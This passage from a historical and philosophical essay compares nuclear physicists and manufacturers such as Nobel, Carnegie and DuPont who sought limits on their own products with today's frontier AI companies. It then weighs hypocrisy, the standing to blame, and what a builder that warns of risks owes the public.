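Americans were less certain than Truman. In a poll taken around the time of his announcement, 73% supported building the hydrogen bomb and 18% opposed it. But when pollsters asked whether to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first, people split almost evenly, and in March 68% wanted to try for international control before going ahead, though most expected the attempt to fail. Many people therefore held something like Fermi and Rabi's position without knowing it, because the annex was secret. That same month Truman secretly ordered preparations for mass production,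 partly because of the news that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union.

### Bethe's change of mind

In October 1949, Teller asked Bethe to come back to Los Alamos and work on the Super. Bethe considered it, then talked at length with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a war with such weapons would be like. They agreed that even if America won, the world that remained would not be worth preserving, and Bethe refused Teller's request.

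Bethe then opposed the hydrogen bomb in public. In February 1950 he and 11 other physicists asked the government to promise never to use it first. In *The Hydrogen Bomb*, published that April, Bethe (1950) argued that America's quarrel with the Soviet Union was mainly about means. Americans had little objection to a decent living for everybody, but they hated labour camps and the suppression of free speech. A country that defended its values by killing millions of civilians would therefore undermine its own cause. The only reason he accepted for building the weapon was to deter the Soviet Union from using its own, and he thought atomic bombs could probably do that.

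When Bethe told the director of Los Alamos in February that developing the bomb was morally wrong, he added that he might reconsider his decision not to work on it if war broke out. The Korean War began in June, and he started work that summer. Four years later, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said his main motive had been to prove that the weapon was impossible, which would have protected both the United States and the Soviet Union.

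This hope was reasonable at the time, because calculations by Stanislaw Ulam, and later by Ulam and Fermi together, were showing that Teller's design would probably fail. But the expertise needed to prove that a bomb could not work could also help make it work. Early in 1951 Teller and Ulam found a new method, which used radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel. Bethe presented the idea to the advisory committee at a meeting in Princeton that June. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, he recalled that Teller thought Oppenheimer and Rabi would find it more convincing coming from Bethe. Bethe was back at Los Alamos in early 1952, while physicists there solved major problems in the design. The United States tested the device that November.

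Bethe gave his reasons for working on the hydrogen bomb in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, an essay he wrote in 1954 but could not publish until the government declassified it. Bethe (1982) still called the weapon a calamity and thought America should have explored an agreement first. But he wrote that once a race has begun, "one clearly must endeavor to win it".

That principle fits badly with the rest of the essay. Bethe also wrote that if the Soviet Union had built the bomb and America had not, America's position "would not be untenable". If so, losing the race would have been bad but bearable, and he needed another reason to help win it. In 1968 he told the New York Times Magazine that somebody else would have worked on the bomb if he had not, and that at Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament. He added that he sometimes wished he were a more consistent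 idealist.

In July 1995, in a letter marking 50 years since Hiroshima, the 89-year-old Bethe asked scientists everywhere to do what he had not done and "cease and desist" from developing, improving or making nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Governments might not agree to stop, he wrote, but individual scientists could still influence them "by withholding their skills". The Federation of American Scientists (1995) presented the appeal at a conference in Hiroshima. Weisskopf endorsed it, and so did Glenn Seaborg, the only member of the 1949 committee who had leaned towards building the Super.

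Bethe told The Christian Science Monitor that 50 nuclear weapons would be enough for America instead of 20,000, but that the world could not go down to zero because of countries such as Iraq and North Korea. He made his appeal when refusing had become much easier, because the Cold War was over and the superpowers were dismantling weapons. When he joined in 1950, he believed that his country might lose a race.

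### Sakharov and the balance of power

Andrei Sakharov joined a Soviet group studying the hydrogen bomb in 1948. He wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that nobody asked whether he wanted to, but he worked with conviction because he thought the world would be safer if neither superpower had a monopoly on such a weapon. He helped design the Soviet bomb tested in 1953 and the far more powerful one tested in November 1955.

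The 1955 Soviet bomb test killed a soldier and a small girl. At the celebratory dinner, Sakharov toasted the hope that Soviet bombs would always explode over test sites and never over cities. The marshal in charge of the test replied with a crude joke, which Sakharov took to mean that scientists should make the weapon and leave its use to others.

In a 1958 paper, Sakharov assumed that even a tiny dose of radiation carries a small risk, and estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would harm or kill about 10,000 people over thousands of years. By this estimate, 50 megatons of testing would harm or kill half a million people. No doctor could ever identify any of them, just as none of Glover's villagers could notice one missing bean.

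In 1961 Sakharov argued in a note to Khrushchev that new tests would mainly help the Americans. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues and told him to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov then helped design the 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded that October. The next year he tried and failed to stop a test that he thought merely duplicated another. He then passed on a colleague's suggestion to ban all tests except underground ones, as the 1963 treaty did. He was proud of his part in the treaty, though American and British leaders had proposed the same limits earlier.

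Sakharov could build bombs and oppose atmospheric tests without contradicting himself, because a balance between the superpowers did not require fallout. Like someone who asks for AI development to be paced, he wanted a limit that let the work continue. He stayed in the weapons programme until 1968, when the authorities removed him for publishing an essay abroad on peace and intellectual freedom.

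### Whether anyone could have stopped the hydrogen bomb

Sakharov thought American restraint on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 would have achieved nothing. In his *Memoirs* he wrote that Stalin and his circle already understood what the weapon could do and would have gone ahead whatever America did. They would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have exploited it as soon as they could. He therefore thought Teller had been right about the need to build the bomb, although he admired Oppenheimer.

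Several American writers have argued that the United States missed chances to limit the hydrogen bomb. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, complained in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that Truman's government never seriously examined the proposal from Fermi and Rabi. "Crossing the Rubicon" (1989), by Barton Bernstein, studies a second opportunity in 1952, when Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war, wanted to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test and offer the Soviet Union an agreement not to test. Officials went ahead on schedule. Bush said two years later that the test had ended any chance of the only kind of agreement he had thought possible.

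The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Sakharov was predicting how Stalin would have responded, whereas Bundy and Bernstein mainly argued that America should have tried to find out, without claiming that he would probably have agreed. If a lasting ban would have helped America 20 times as much as a year's delay would have hurt it, a 5% chance of getting the ban was enough to justify waiting a year.

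The risk of waiting matters more to this argument than Stalin's character does. Herbert York, a physicist who later directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, estimated that risk in *The Advisors* (1976). He concluded that if America had waited to start until after the Soviet test of 1953, then even in the worst plausible case it would have fallen only slightly behind, and its large stock of atomic bombs would have protected it. Bethe suggested an even less risky course, in which Los Alamos would have continued its theoretical work during the talks but built no hardware.

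Evidence from the Soviet side mostly supports Sakharov. His own group started before Truman's decision, so Stalin was not merely copying America. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), found little reason to think Stalin would have responded to American restraint. But the Soviet government also ordered a more intensive programme within a month of Truman's announcement, so the announcement seems to have sped up Soviet work. Bethe wrote in April 1950 that the Soviet Union must at least have increased its effort.

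American tests may also have helped Soviet designers directly. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that Fuchs could have given away only Teller's early mistakes, and that if anyone gave away the real secret, it was those who insisted on testing the new design as soon as possible. Fallout from a test can reveal how a bomb works, but Sakharov's story suggests that the 1952 test revealed little. He and a colleague collected fresh snow after the explosion to analyse it, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

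A permanent ban on hydrogen bombs was unlikely while Stalin lived, but he died in March 1953, before either the United States or the Soviet Union had one that an aircraft could carry. His successors were more willing to negotiate. A delay that seemed pointless in 1950 might have lasted until they took power, although nobody could have planned on that.

### How much influence insiders had

Szilard and Einstein's 1939 letter helped start the atomic project, but Szilard's 1945 petition, with 70 signatures, did not stop the bomb's use. By then the government was at war and had spent about $2 billion on the project, and he was asking it to hold back, whereas in 1939 he had offered it something it turned out to want.

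An official position gave scientists some influence, but not enough to prevail. The advisory committee persuaded a majority of the Atomic Energy Commission, then lost to people who had influence with the president. Rabi regretted that the members had gone home after their meeting while Teller's allies lobbied in Washington. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb counted against him.

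Physicists' refusals to work on the hydrogen bomb made it harder to recruit others. In 1950 the director of Los Alamos complained that physicists took their lead from Oppenheimer and Bethe, and asked whether someone could persuade Oppenheimer to be more than "neutral". Richard Feynman and other leading theorists turned the project down. Yet these refusals probably caused little delay, because the project lacked a workable idea. Bethe testified that more people could not have sped it up before 1951.

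Bethe and Sakharov later had some success against atmospheric tests. As a presidential adviser, Bethe helped persuade the American government to accept a ban on them. Their weapons work gave both men access and authority that outside critics did not have, which supports the argument for staying inside weapons programs. But their governments were already moving toward their position on testing, and the ban let both countries keep developing weapons.

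### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI researchers often compare themselves with these physicists. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told the New York Times in 2023 that he used to paraphrase this remark when people asked how he could work on something dangerous. He no longer did so, and had just left Google to speak freely about the risks.

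Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, drew a different lesson in "Are You Really in a Race?" (2022), warning that people in AI could repeat the mistake Szilard and his colleagues made. They thought they were racing Germany, but the German government had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb project. American AI companies do have rivals, since they release competing models every few months. Belfield's warning applies better to claims about how close China is, or about what a competitor is training in secret. A builder who relies on such a claim should keep checking it, as Rotblat did.

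The physicists had some excuses that AI companies lack. They worked for governments during a world war or soon after one, and elected leaders made the final decisions. The head of an AI company chooses what to build and when to release it, so Amodei and Altman have some of Truman's power as well as Bethe's knowledge. The physicists were also bound by much stricter secrecy. Rotblat could not tell his friends why he was leaving, whereas more than 1,100 AI employees signed a public statement in July 2026. Some of Rotblat's colleagues worried about their careers, but none of them stood to profit from the bomb as shareholders. Many AI researchers would become much richer if their company won, which gives others more reason to examine their arguments for continuing.

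The most important difference between atomic bombs and AI is how they cause harm. A stored atomic bomb kills nobody until someone decides to use it, so Rotblat could coherently want the Allies to have one and never drop it. An AI system has to run to be useful, and researchers fear that one could escape human control without anyone choosing to cause harm. A promise never to use AI as a weapon, like the promise Bethe wanted in 1950, would not remove that danger.

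In 1942 Teller's first rough calculations suggested that a fusion explosion might ignite light elements in the earth. Better calculations that summer indicated that it would not. Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, asked AI companies to make a similar calculation of the chance that they would lose control of their systems.

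There is no such calculation for AI that all researchers would accept. Compton's colleagues could work from known physics, while estimates for AI rest mostly on judgement. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers every developer over a decade, not just Anthropic, but it is over 30,000 times the limit Compton described.

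## Manufacturers who asked for limits on their own products

The physicists earned about the same salaries however many bombs their governments built, but manufacturers who ask for limits on their own products appear to be asking to sell less. How much credit they deserve depends on whether they propose a specific rule, accept some loss in working for it, and comply once it takes effect.

### Nobel and the weapon that would end war

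Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, once called war "the greatest of all crimes", but he also worked on weapons. Dynamite was used mostly for mines, tunnels and railways. In 1887, Nobel patented ballistite, a smokeless powder for guns, which he later sold to Italy. He bought Bofors, a Swedish arms maker, shortly before his death in 1896 (National Geographic, 2017).

Alfred Nobel's friend Bertha von Suttner wrote the pacifist novel *Lay Down Your Arms* and campaigned through peace congresses. Nobel told her, "My factories may well put an end to war before your congresses". Evan Andrews, on the History channel's website, dates the remark to an 1890 letter, while Suttner's memoirs place it in an 1892 conversation. Nobel expected that once two armies could destroy each other in a second, civilised nations would recoil in horror and disband their troops.

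Suttner thought governments could end war by agreement. She wanted treaties that sent disputes to arbitration, a union of states that would resist any attacker together, and an international court. According to the biography *Bertha von Suttner*, she promised Nobel in 1892 to keep him informed about the peace movement and, if possible, convince him that it worked. The following January he wrote to her about a peace prize he hoped to found. Peter Nobel (2001), a descendant of his brother, quotes the will of 1895, which set up the prize for work towards fraternity between nations, smaller standing armies and the peace congresses that Nobel had doubted. Suttner won it in 1905.

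She died in June 1914, weeks before the start of a war that killed about ten million soldiers. That war doesn't strictly refute Nobel, because no army in 1914 could destroy another in a second. Nuclear weapons come much closer to what he imagined. The countries that have them have so far avoided all-out war with one another, but none has disbanded its army. A bigger problem with his theory is that it never gives a manufacturer a reason to stop. If a weapon fails to end war, the theory implies that the manufacturer should build a deadlier one, and people die from every weapon that fails.

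In 1891 Nobel proposed that European governments promise, for one year, to take their disputes to a tribunal or at least postpone fighting until the year was over. But he never asked for a limit on explosives, and he made his largest sacrifice for peace in his will, so he kept that money while he was alive.

### Carnegie's armour plate

In his 1886 book *Triumphant Democracy*, the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie praised the United States for having hardly any warships. In January 1890 he wrote to ask whether his Homestead works could make armour plate to the US Navy's specifications, and he took a contract that year. He defended this by arguing that armour protects sailors and kills nobody, and that a citizen should help when his government asks.

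The first part of this defence is weak, since armour lets a battleship survive long enough to use its guns. Carnegie also could not say that the Navy would have had its armour just as soon without him. The Navy had turned to him because its only other supplier, Bethlehem Iron, was behind schedule.

Homestead workers then told the Navy that the company was cheating. The Navy fined it, and a House committee investigated. A memorandum on the committee's 1894 report, *Investigation of Carnegie Steel Company by House Naval Affairs Committee*, lists charges including that the company had systematically given inspectors false reports of how it treated the plates and had secretly stretched test samples to make the steel seem stronger. That December, Carnegie wrote to Senator Matthew Quay of Pennsylvania, asking for a provision to protect the company from fines as long as its armour met the specifications.

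American Heritage's *Armor Plate Scandal* takes the company's side. Some plates were 20% better than the contract required, and the Navy concluded that all of them should have been that good. The contract also forbade blowholes, small cavities that the works superintendent called inevitable. The article describes much of the apparent fraud as an ill-advised attempt to protect the Navy from its own unreasonable demands. But the company could have told the Navy that the standards were unreasonable. By falsifying the tests instead, it took the decision away from the Navy, whose sailors would depend on the armour.

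The claimed duty to the government also depended on price. *Armor Plate for the Navy* recounts that Congress ordered the Navy secretary to find out what armour really cost before he signed contracts for three new battleships. He thought about $400 a ton was fair, but Congress set a limit of $300, and neither Carnegie nor Bethlehem would sell at that price.

Carnegie was more specific than Nobel about what he wanted. In 1897 he supported a treaty that would have sent disputes between the United States and Britain to arbitration, and in 1911 he supported similar treaties with Britain and France. His company made armour in 1897, so he was campaigning for a treaty that might have reduced its sales. The Senate rejected that treaty and weakened the later ones until President Taft gave up on them. Carnegie no longer owned the company by 1911, having sold it to the founders of U.S. Steel in 1901.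 In 1910 he endowed a foundation to abolish war, giving it $10 million in bonds from U.S. Steel, which still made armour at Homestead.

### Undershaft's creed

In George Bernard Shaw's play *Major Barbara* (1905), the arms manufacturer Andrew Undershaft has no such conflict. He believes in selling to anyone who offers an honest price, whatever their cause. He says, "I can make cannons: I cannot make courage and conviction," so good people shouldn't blame him if they would rather preach than buy his weapons and fight the rascals.

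In George Bernard Shaw's *Major Barbara*, the arms manufacturer Andrew Undershaft wants Adolphus Cusins, a professor of Greek, as his successor. Cusins says he will sell weapons to whom he pleases. Undershaft answers that once Cusins runs the works, he will never do as he pleases again. Cusins takes the job anyway, hoping to arm ordinary people against their rulers, but the play ends before he has to turn down an order.

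Undershaft's argument assumes that the good and the wicked can both afford cannons, but a tyrant's victims rarely have the money to outbid him. Still, Undershaft is not a hypocrite, because he doesn't call for limits on the weapons he sells. Other manufacturers could avoid hypocrisy by dropping their own calls for limits, but that wouldn't make the world safer.

His creed still has defenders. *The Sniper and the Psychopath* argues that the profit motive is the best guide to whom the defence industry should sell to. It says that selfish firms have good reason to deal honestly, and that honest dealing draws more countries into a circle of trust. In *Can Arms Be Sold Responsibly in the Global Market?*, Edmund Byrne judges the American arms industry by its environmental impact, its effect on social equity, its profitability and its use of political power. He finds that it fails on all four. Trust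 between a seller and a government also does little for the people that government oppresses.

### Whether someone else sells the weapons

Arms makers today usually need an export licence, so officials decide who may buy. Officials' principles seem to affect sales less than one would expect. *Business as Usual* (2026) compares the eleven largest exporters from 2009 to 2018 and finds that their stated policies on selling to countries at war varied widely, while their actual sales were for the most part remarkably similar.

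Officials often defend a doubtful sale with the replacement argument. In 2014 Hong Kong's police fired British-made tear gas at peaceful protesters. Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said it hardly mattered who had made the gas, because the police could buy it from the United States. American officials often add that the buyer would turn to a rival power, which is a worse-actor argument.

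The philosopher James Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, points out that officials who rely on this defence need to know what other suppliers would sell, how much, when and at what price. He thinks officials should presume that a sale makes a difference, because a buyer usually picks a supplier for some advantage. For example, a regime with $10 million can buy 10,000 rifles at $1,000 each, or 12,500 if another seller's arrival lowers the price to $800. Britain has also issued open licences that set no limit on quantity, and a government can't tell whether sales made a difference if it doesn't know how much its firms have sold.

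Sometimes, though, the regime would get the same weapons on the same terms anyway. Christensen argues that the sale can still do harm. People who see a foreign country arm their oppressor may reasonably conclude that it doesn't care what happens to them, and that insult makes their lives worse. He thinks these insults add up even when one country's weapons only replace another's.

This is enough to show that such a sale does some harm. But to keep the argument simple, Christensen assumes that the sale does no good that could outweigh the insult, so his reply doesn't work against an exporter who says that a rival would attach fewer conditions. The insult must also be a small part of the injury for someone choking on tear gas. Christensen also sketches the objection that the seller exploits the victims, which doesn't depend on the sale causing extra harm. Unlike an undertaker, who profits from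 a death by helping the bereaved, an arms dealer profits from oppression by supplying the oppressor.

There is little evidence on how often another supplier steps in. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) examines two countries to which the United States restricted arms sales. Pakistan bought more from China whenever American supplies stopped, but during the Cold War it mostly got simpler weapons, and it still made concessions to keep its American F-16 fighters flying. Turkey bought a Russian air defence system despite American objections, and the United States expelled Turkey from the programme to build the newer F-35. Turkey then left the Russian system switched off and asked for more F-16s. An earlier American embargo, from 1975 to 1978, had led Turkey to build up its own arms industry, which years later replaced some of the American supplies.

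These cases suggest that replacement is often slow and incomplete for advanced weapons, which need compatible parts, training and maintenance. Rifles are much easier to replace. Even so, Baronchelli (2021), in *Trade in Small Arms and Light Weapons*, finds that embargoes on small arms work and that evasion is not a serious problem. One sign is that embargoes had no significant effect on the trade in sporting guns, which might have grown if dealers had been passing off military weapons as hunting rifles. However, official trade figures can miss smuggling. An embargo also binds many suppliers at once, so its success supports coordinated restraint but is weak evidence of what one country achieves by refusing alone.

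### DuPont and the ozone layer

The American chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the theory, but according to Smith's (1998) analysis of the company's ethics, its chairman promised in advertisements that it would stop making any CFCs that "reputable evidence" showed to be a health hazard.

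DuPont, meanwhile, opposed regulation. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, while European governments let their producers continue making them. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result. From then on, DuPont insisted that any further controls be international. It stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when the threat of further regulation faded.

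In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, DuPont's scientists found that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tested. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for a United Nations protocol to limit emissions worldwide. It said that only cooperation among countries would work, that current emissions were no immediate hazard, and that substitutes could be ready in about five years if someone provided the incentives. DuPont was asking governments to stop the growth of CFC production, but had not yet accepted that production should end.

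Governments went further in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which required production to fall by half. In early 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its old promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on March 4 that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. Less than two weeks later, an international panel reported that ozone had fallen by as much as 3% since 1969 over some densely populated areas. DuPont then called for a complete phase-out, but the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* pointed out that the company gave no date.

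DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995. By its own account, it had cut production for sale by 75% since 1986, had stayed below its treaty allowance for four years, and was continuing at the US government's request. Owners of existing refrigerators and car air conditioners still needed CFCs. Smith thinks DuPont broke its promise, and on a plain reading it did, although it kept to the treaty. The treaty set quantities and dates, whereas the promise depended on what counted as reputable evidence, which DuPont decided for itself. Smith suggests that a company in this position should publish its standard of proof in advance and stop when the evidence meets it.

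### Whether DuPont expected to gain

Many people suspected that DuPont wanted a treaty in order to sell substitutes. CFCs were old, cheap and not very profitable, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. If users replaced 40% of their CFCs at five times the price and did without the rest, they would spend $200 for every $100 they used to spend on CFCs. The substitutes cost more to make, but fewer companies could make them, so profit margins would probably be higher too. Customers would not pay the higher price while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs.

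Dialogue Earth adds that DuPont patented a way to make the leading substitute in 1980 and applied for more than 20 patents around the time of the treaty. In 1988 the head of the division that made CFCs spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market".

Ted Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, rejects part of this story in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). Chemists had known of possible substitutes since the 1970s, but the breakthroughs that made them practical came after the treaty, because companies feared its limits. He traces the tale of a secret DuPont breakthrough to executives at ICI, a British rival. American producers had supported something like a freeze but protested loudly when negotiators proposed much deeper cuts.

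DuPont's spending also suggests that it had no substitute ready. Smith found that before 1988, the share of sales it spent on substitutes was less than half the share it typically spent on research. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts its spending on substitutes at over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

Parson's evidence suggests that DuPont did not have a finished invention, but Maxwell and Briscoe need only show that the company expected to do better than its rivals once everyone had to switch. That expectation probably made a worldwide limit easier for DuPont to accept, and more attractive than another American one. It explains the timing of DuPont's two big changes of position less well, because each came soon after bad news about ozone, though the same news also made strict regulation at home more likely.

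The gains were smaller than DuPont had hoped. Electronics firms switched to cleaning circuit boards with water, or stopped cleaning them altogether. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and set an end date for some of the substitutes. DuPont also resisted a faster phaseout when it was against the company's interests. According to the Cry Wolf Project, DuPont testified in January 1990 that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". By 1991 its executives were urging the government to speed up the phaseout. The United States stopped nearly all CFC production at the end of 1995 without such disruption.

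### What separates these manufacturers

There is little reason to doubt that Nobel and Carnegie hated war, but they asked governments to behave better, never to limit explosives or armour. DuPont, the least idealistic of the three, asked for a limit on its own product that inspectors could measure in tonnes and every large producer would have to follow. It also contributed to by far the best result. The Montreal Protocol has halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-destroying chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

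Governments shouldn't reject a rule just because the manufacturer proposing it hopes to profit, but they have good reason to let someone else write the details. If they had adopted only what DuPont supported in 1986, factories might have gone on making CFCs at about the same rate for years. But outside scientists kept measuring the ozone, and negotiators asked for more than the industry had offered.

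DuPont also had unusually little to lose, because CFCs brought in about 2% of its sales and it could sell substitutes to the same customers. A company whose main business is frontier AI has no comparable substitute to offer if governments halt development. It might still gain from rules that slowed development, if newcomers couldn't afford to follow them.

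## Hypocrisy, credibility and what such a builder owes

DuPont's profits from CFCs did not affect whether CFCs destroy ozone, and a company that builds AI can likewise be right that AI is dangerous. Rejecting a warning because the speaker ignores it is a fallacy called *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too".

A speaker's conduct is some evidence of what the speaker believes. Someone who says a bridge is about to collapse and then walks across it probably doesn't believe the warning. But the evidence is weak if the speaker has a reason to act that way whether or not the warning is sincere. Amodei has such a reason while he expects his rivals to keep building AI.

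A hypocritical builder may also lose the right to condemn its rivals and the trust of people who can't check its warning for themselves.

### The standing to blame

Many philosophers think hypocrites forfeit the standing to blame, which is the moral position a person needs to criticise others. G. A. Cohen's "Casting the First Stone" (2006) began with a radio interview in which Israel's ambassador to Britain condemned Palestinian attacks on civilians. Cohen asked whether the ambassador was in a position to condemn the attacks, a separate question from whether they were wrong. He described two replies that can silence a critic even when the criticism is true. "Look who's talking" means the critic has done something similar or worse. "You're involved in it yourself" means the critic helped cause the act, for example by ordering it, assisting it or leaving the other person no better option.

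A builder that condemns its rivals for racing can be told that it is racing too, and that its own progress pushes them to go faster. Including itself in the rule it proposes shows that it wants no special treatment later, but it is still racing now. The second objection is harder to answer. If Anthropic's success makes OpenAI hurry, Anthropic is partly responsible for the hurry it condemns, however careful it is with its own models.

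R. Jay Wallace argued in "Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons" (2010) that people who blame others for breaking a standard commit themselves to examining their own conduct by it. Hypocrites avoid that examination, shielding themselves from disapproval while exposing others to it, and so treat their own interests as more important than other people's. On this account, a builder that criticizes others for racing has to accept the same criticism of its own racing today, and a promise to obey a future law is not enough. Pachocki came close to accepting it when he denied that researchers should collectively speed up the field and admitted in the same essay that he was helping to do so.

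In "Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame" (2018), Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller define hypocrites as people who are disposed to blame others but not themselves for breaking a norm, with nothing to justify the difference. They think the right to blame rests on the equality of persons, and that hypocrites lose this right, only for that norm, because they implicitly reject that equality.

Whether a builder can criticize its rivals without hypocrisy depends largely on which norm it appeals to. A racing builder breaks the norm "Nobody should develop AI at full speed" just as its rivals do, but it can consistently say that everybody should accept a binding agreement to slow down, provided it would sign one. A company that tests its models for dangerous abilities can blame another for not doing so, even if both are racing. A builder that calls for a slower pace can also criticize others more consistently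 than one that says all development is wrong, because only the second breaks its own norm simply by building.

Much of what builders say in public, such as that Congress should limit how fast everyone develops AI, doesn't blame anyone. Their standing to blame others matters more when they describe competitors or China as untrustworthy, which Coxon and Zarkesh both thought Anthropic did too readily.

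Macalester Bell, in "The Standing to Blame: A Critique" (2013), doubts that hypocrites lose their standing to blame others. Hypocrisy is a fault in the critic, but the criticism may still be deserved and may still do good. That seems right for AI, where most of the people in danger are bystanders. They gain if a reckless company slows down, even if a hypocrite shamed it into doing so.

Wallace and Kutz, the philosopher of complicity, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised and published on November 18, 2026. The signers concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They wrote that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to court investors, staff and the public while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying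 for self-serving rules.

Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, and that the statement soon had over 1,000 signatures. Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signers rarely agree but all see a threat in a company that has convinced itself that its dominance benefits everyone. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the signers include accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible.

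Anthropic could answer some of its critics by pointing to their own conduct, although that would not affect whether their charges are true. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Guillaume Verdon founded the accelerationist movement, so he can hardly object to speed. By Fritz and Miller's test, though, Verdon can still blame Anthropic for misleading people about safety, since he has never presented himself as careful.

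### How people react to hypocrites

In "Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?" (2017), Jillian Jordan and three colleagues proposed that people dislike hypocrites for gaining a good reputation they haven't earned. On their account, when someone condemns an act, listeners assume that the speaker doesn't do such things.

In the first of their five studies, 619 people recruited online read short stories about misconduct, such as a runner taking banned drugs or a student cheating on a take-home exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only if the story didn't reveal how that character behaved. In the second study, condemning the misconduct improved a character's reputation more than explicitly denying doing it. In the third, participants judged a hypocrite more harshly than a character who directly lied about behaving well.

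The fourth study introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemned something and admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Participants did not hold the contradiction against them. The fifth showed that the admission had to concern the same fault, since participants did not forgive hypocrites who confessed to something unrelated.

Amodei's remark that being ahead "also accelerates the field" is the relevant kind of admission, unlike a general statement that Anthropic sometimes makes mistakes. But the participants judged small misdeeds by invented people, and may be less forgiving of someone whose admitted fault endangers them and makes him rich.

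People may forgive an adviser's hypocrisy and still not follow the advice. "Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice" (2016), by Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber, reports two online surveys of about 3,000 Americans in all. Participants read about a climate researcher who advised people to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport, and who was randomly described as having a large or a small carbon footprint. A large footprint greatly reduced the researcher's credibility and made participants less willing to say they would change their own habits. The effect was large even among people who thought climate change was important.

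Participants minded a researcher's wasteful home more than the researcher's flights to give talks, perhaps because they accepted that a speaker has to travel. If so, some people might make a similar allowance for a company that says it needs frontier models to study their dangers.

AI companies mostly ask for laws, and rarely ask their listeners to change their habits. A 2019 study by the same three researchers, "Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support", is closer to this case. It found that a large footprint also reduced support for the policies the speaker proposed, but that speakers who had since cut their emissions recovered much of their credibility. Both studies recorded what people said they would do or support, which is easier to change than what they do. Still, a builder that wants a law has a practical reason, apart from any duty, to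 restrain itself a little first.

### Wisor's four responsibilities

Even if a builder's work is justified, it may owe something in return. Wisor, who analysed the worse-actor argument, thought that anyone who does a bad thing to keep out someone worse takes on four responsibilities:

- Integrity. They act reluctantly and seldom. An institution should also have public procedures for identifying the most objectionable things it does and explaining how it will reform them or make up for them.
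- Open condemnation. They say publicly that the act is bad and what they would prefer, which gives other people a standard to hold them to.
- Work for better rules. They keep their own conduct to the highest standard and try to bring about rules under which nobody faces the same choice. If most governments won't agree, a smaller group can adopt rules and penalise those who stay out.
- Compensation. They pay a larger share than others towards the people the act harms. George the chemist, for instance, might have to give part of his salary to charities that help survivors of war.

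Wisor worried that accepting the worse-actor argument at all would encourage people to abuse it. He answered that people already abuse it, and that attaching responsibilities to it makes it harder to use. He gave no formula for how much of each responsibility would be enough.

His account covers cases in which one actor keeps another out, whereas AI companies mostly compete without keeping one another out. Still, a company that defends itself by pointing to worse actors can hardly ask to be held to looser conditions than his. Outsiders can check whether it has said when it would stop, how candid it is about the risk, whether its lobbying matches its speeches, and what it has given up.

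### Saying when it would stop

In Wisor's view, George the chemist would lose his integrity if he accepted every promotion. Zarkesh describes a similar progression at Anthropic. At first the company wasn't sure it should do research on more capable models. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see pushing forward as desirable. Each step may have been reasonable when the company took it. If the company had written down a stopping condition at the start, somebody would have had to notice how far it had moved.

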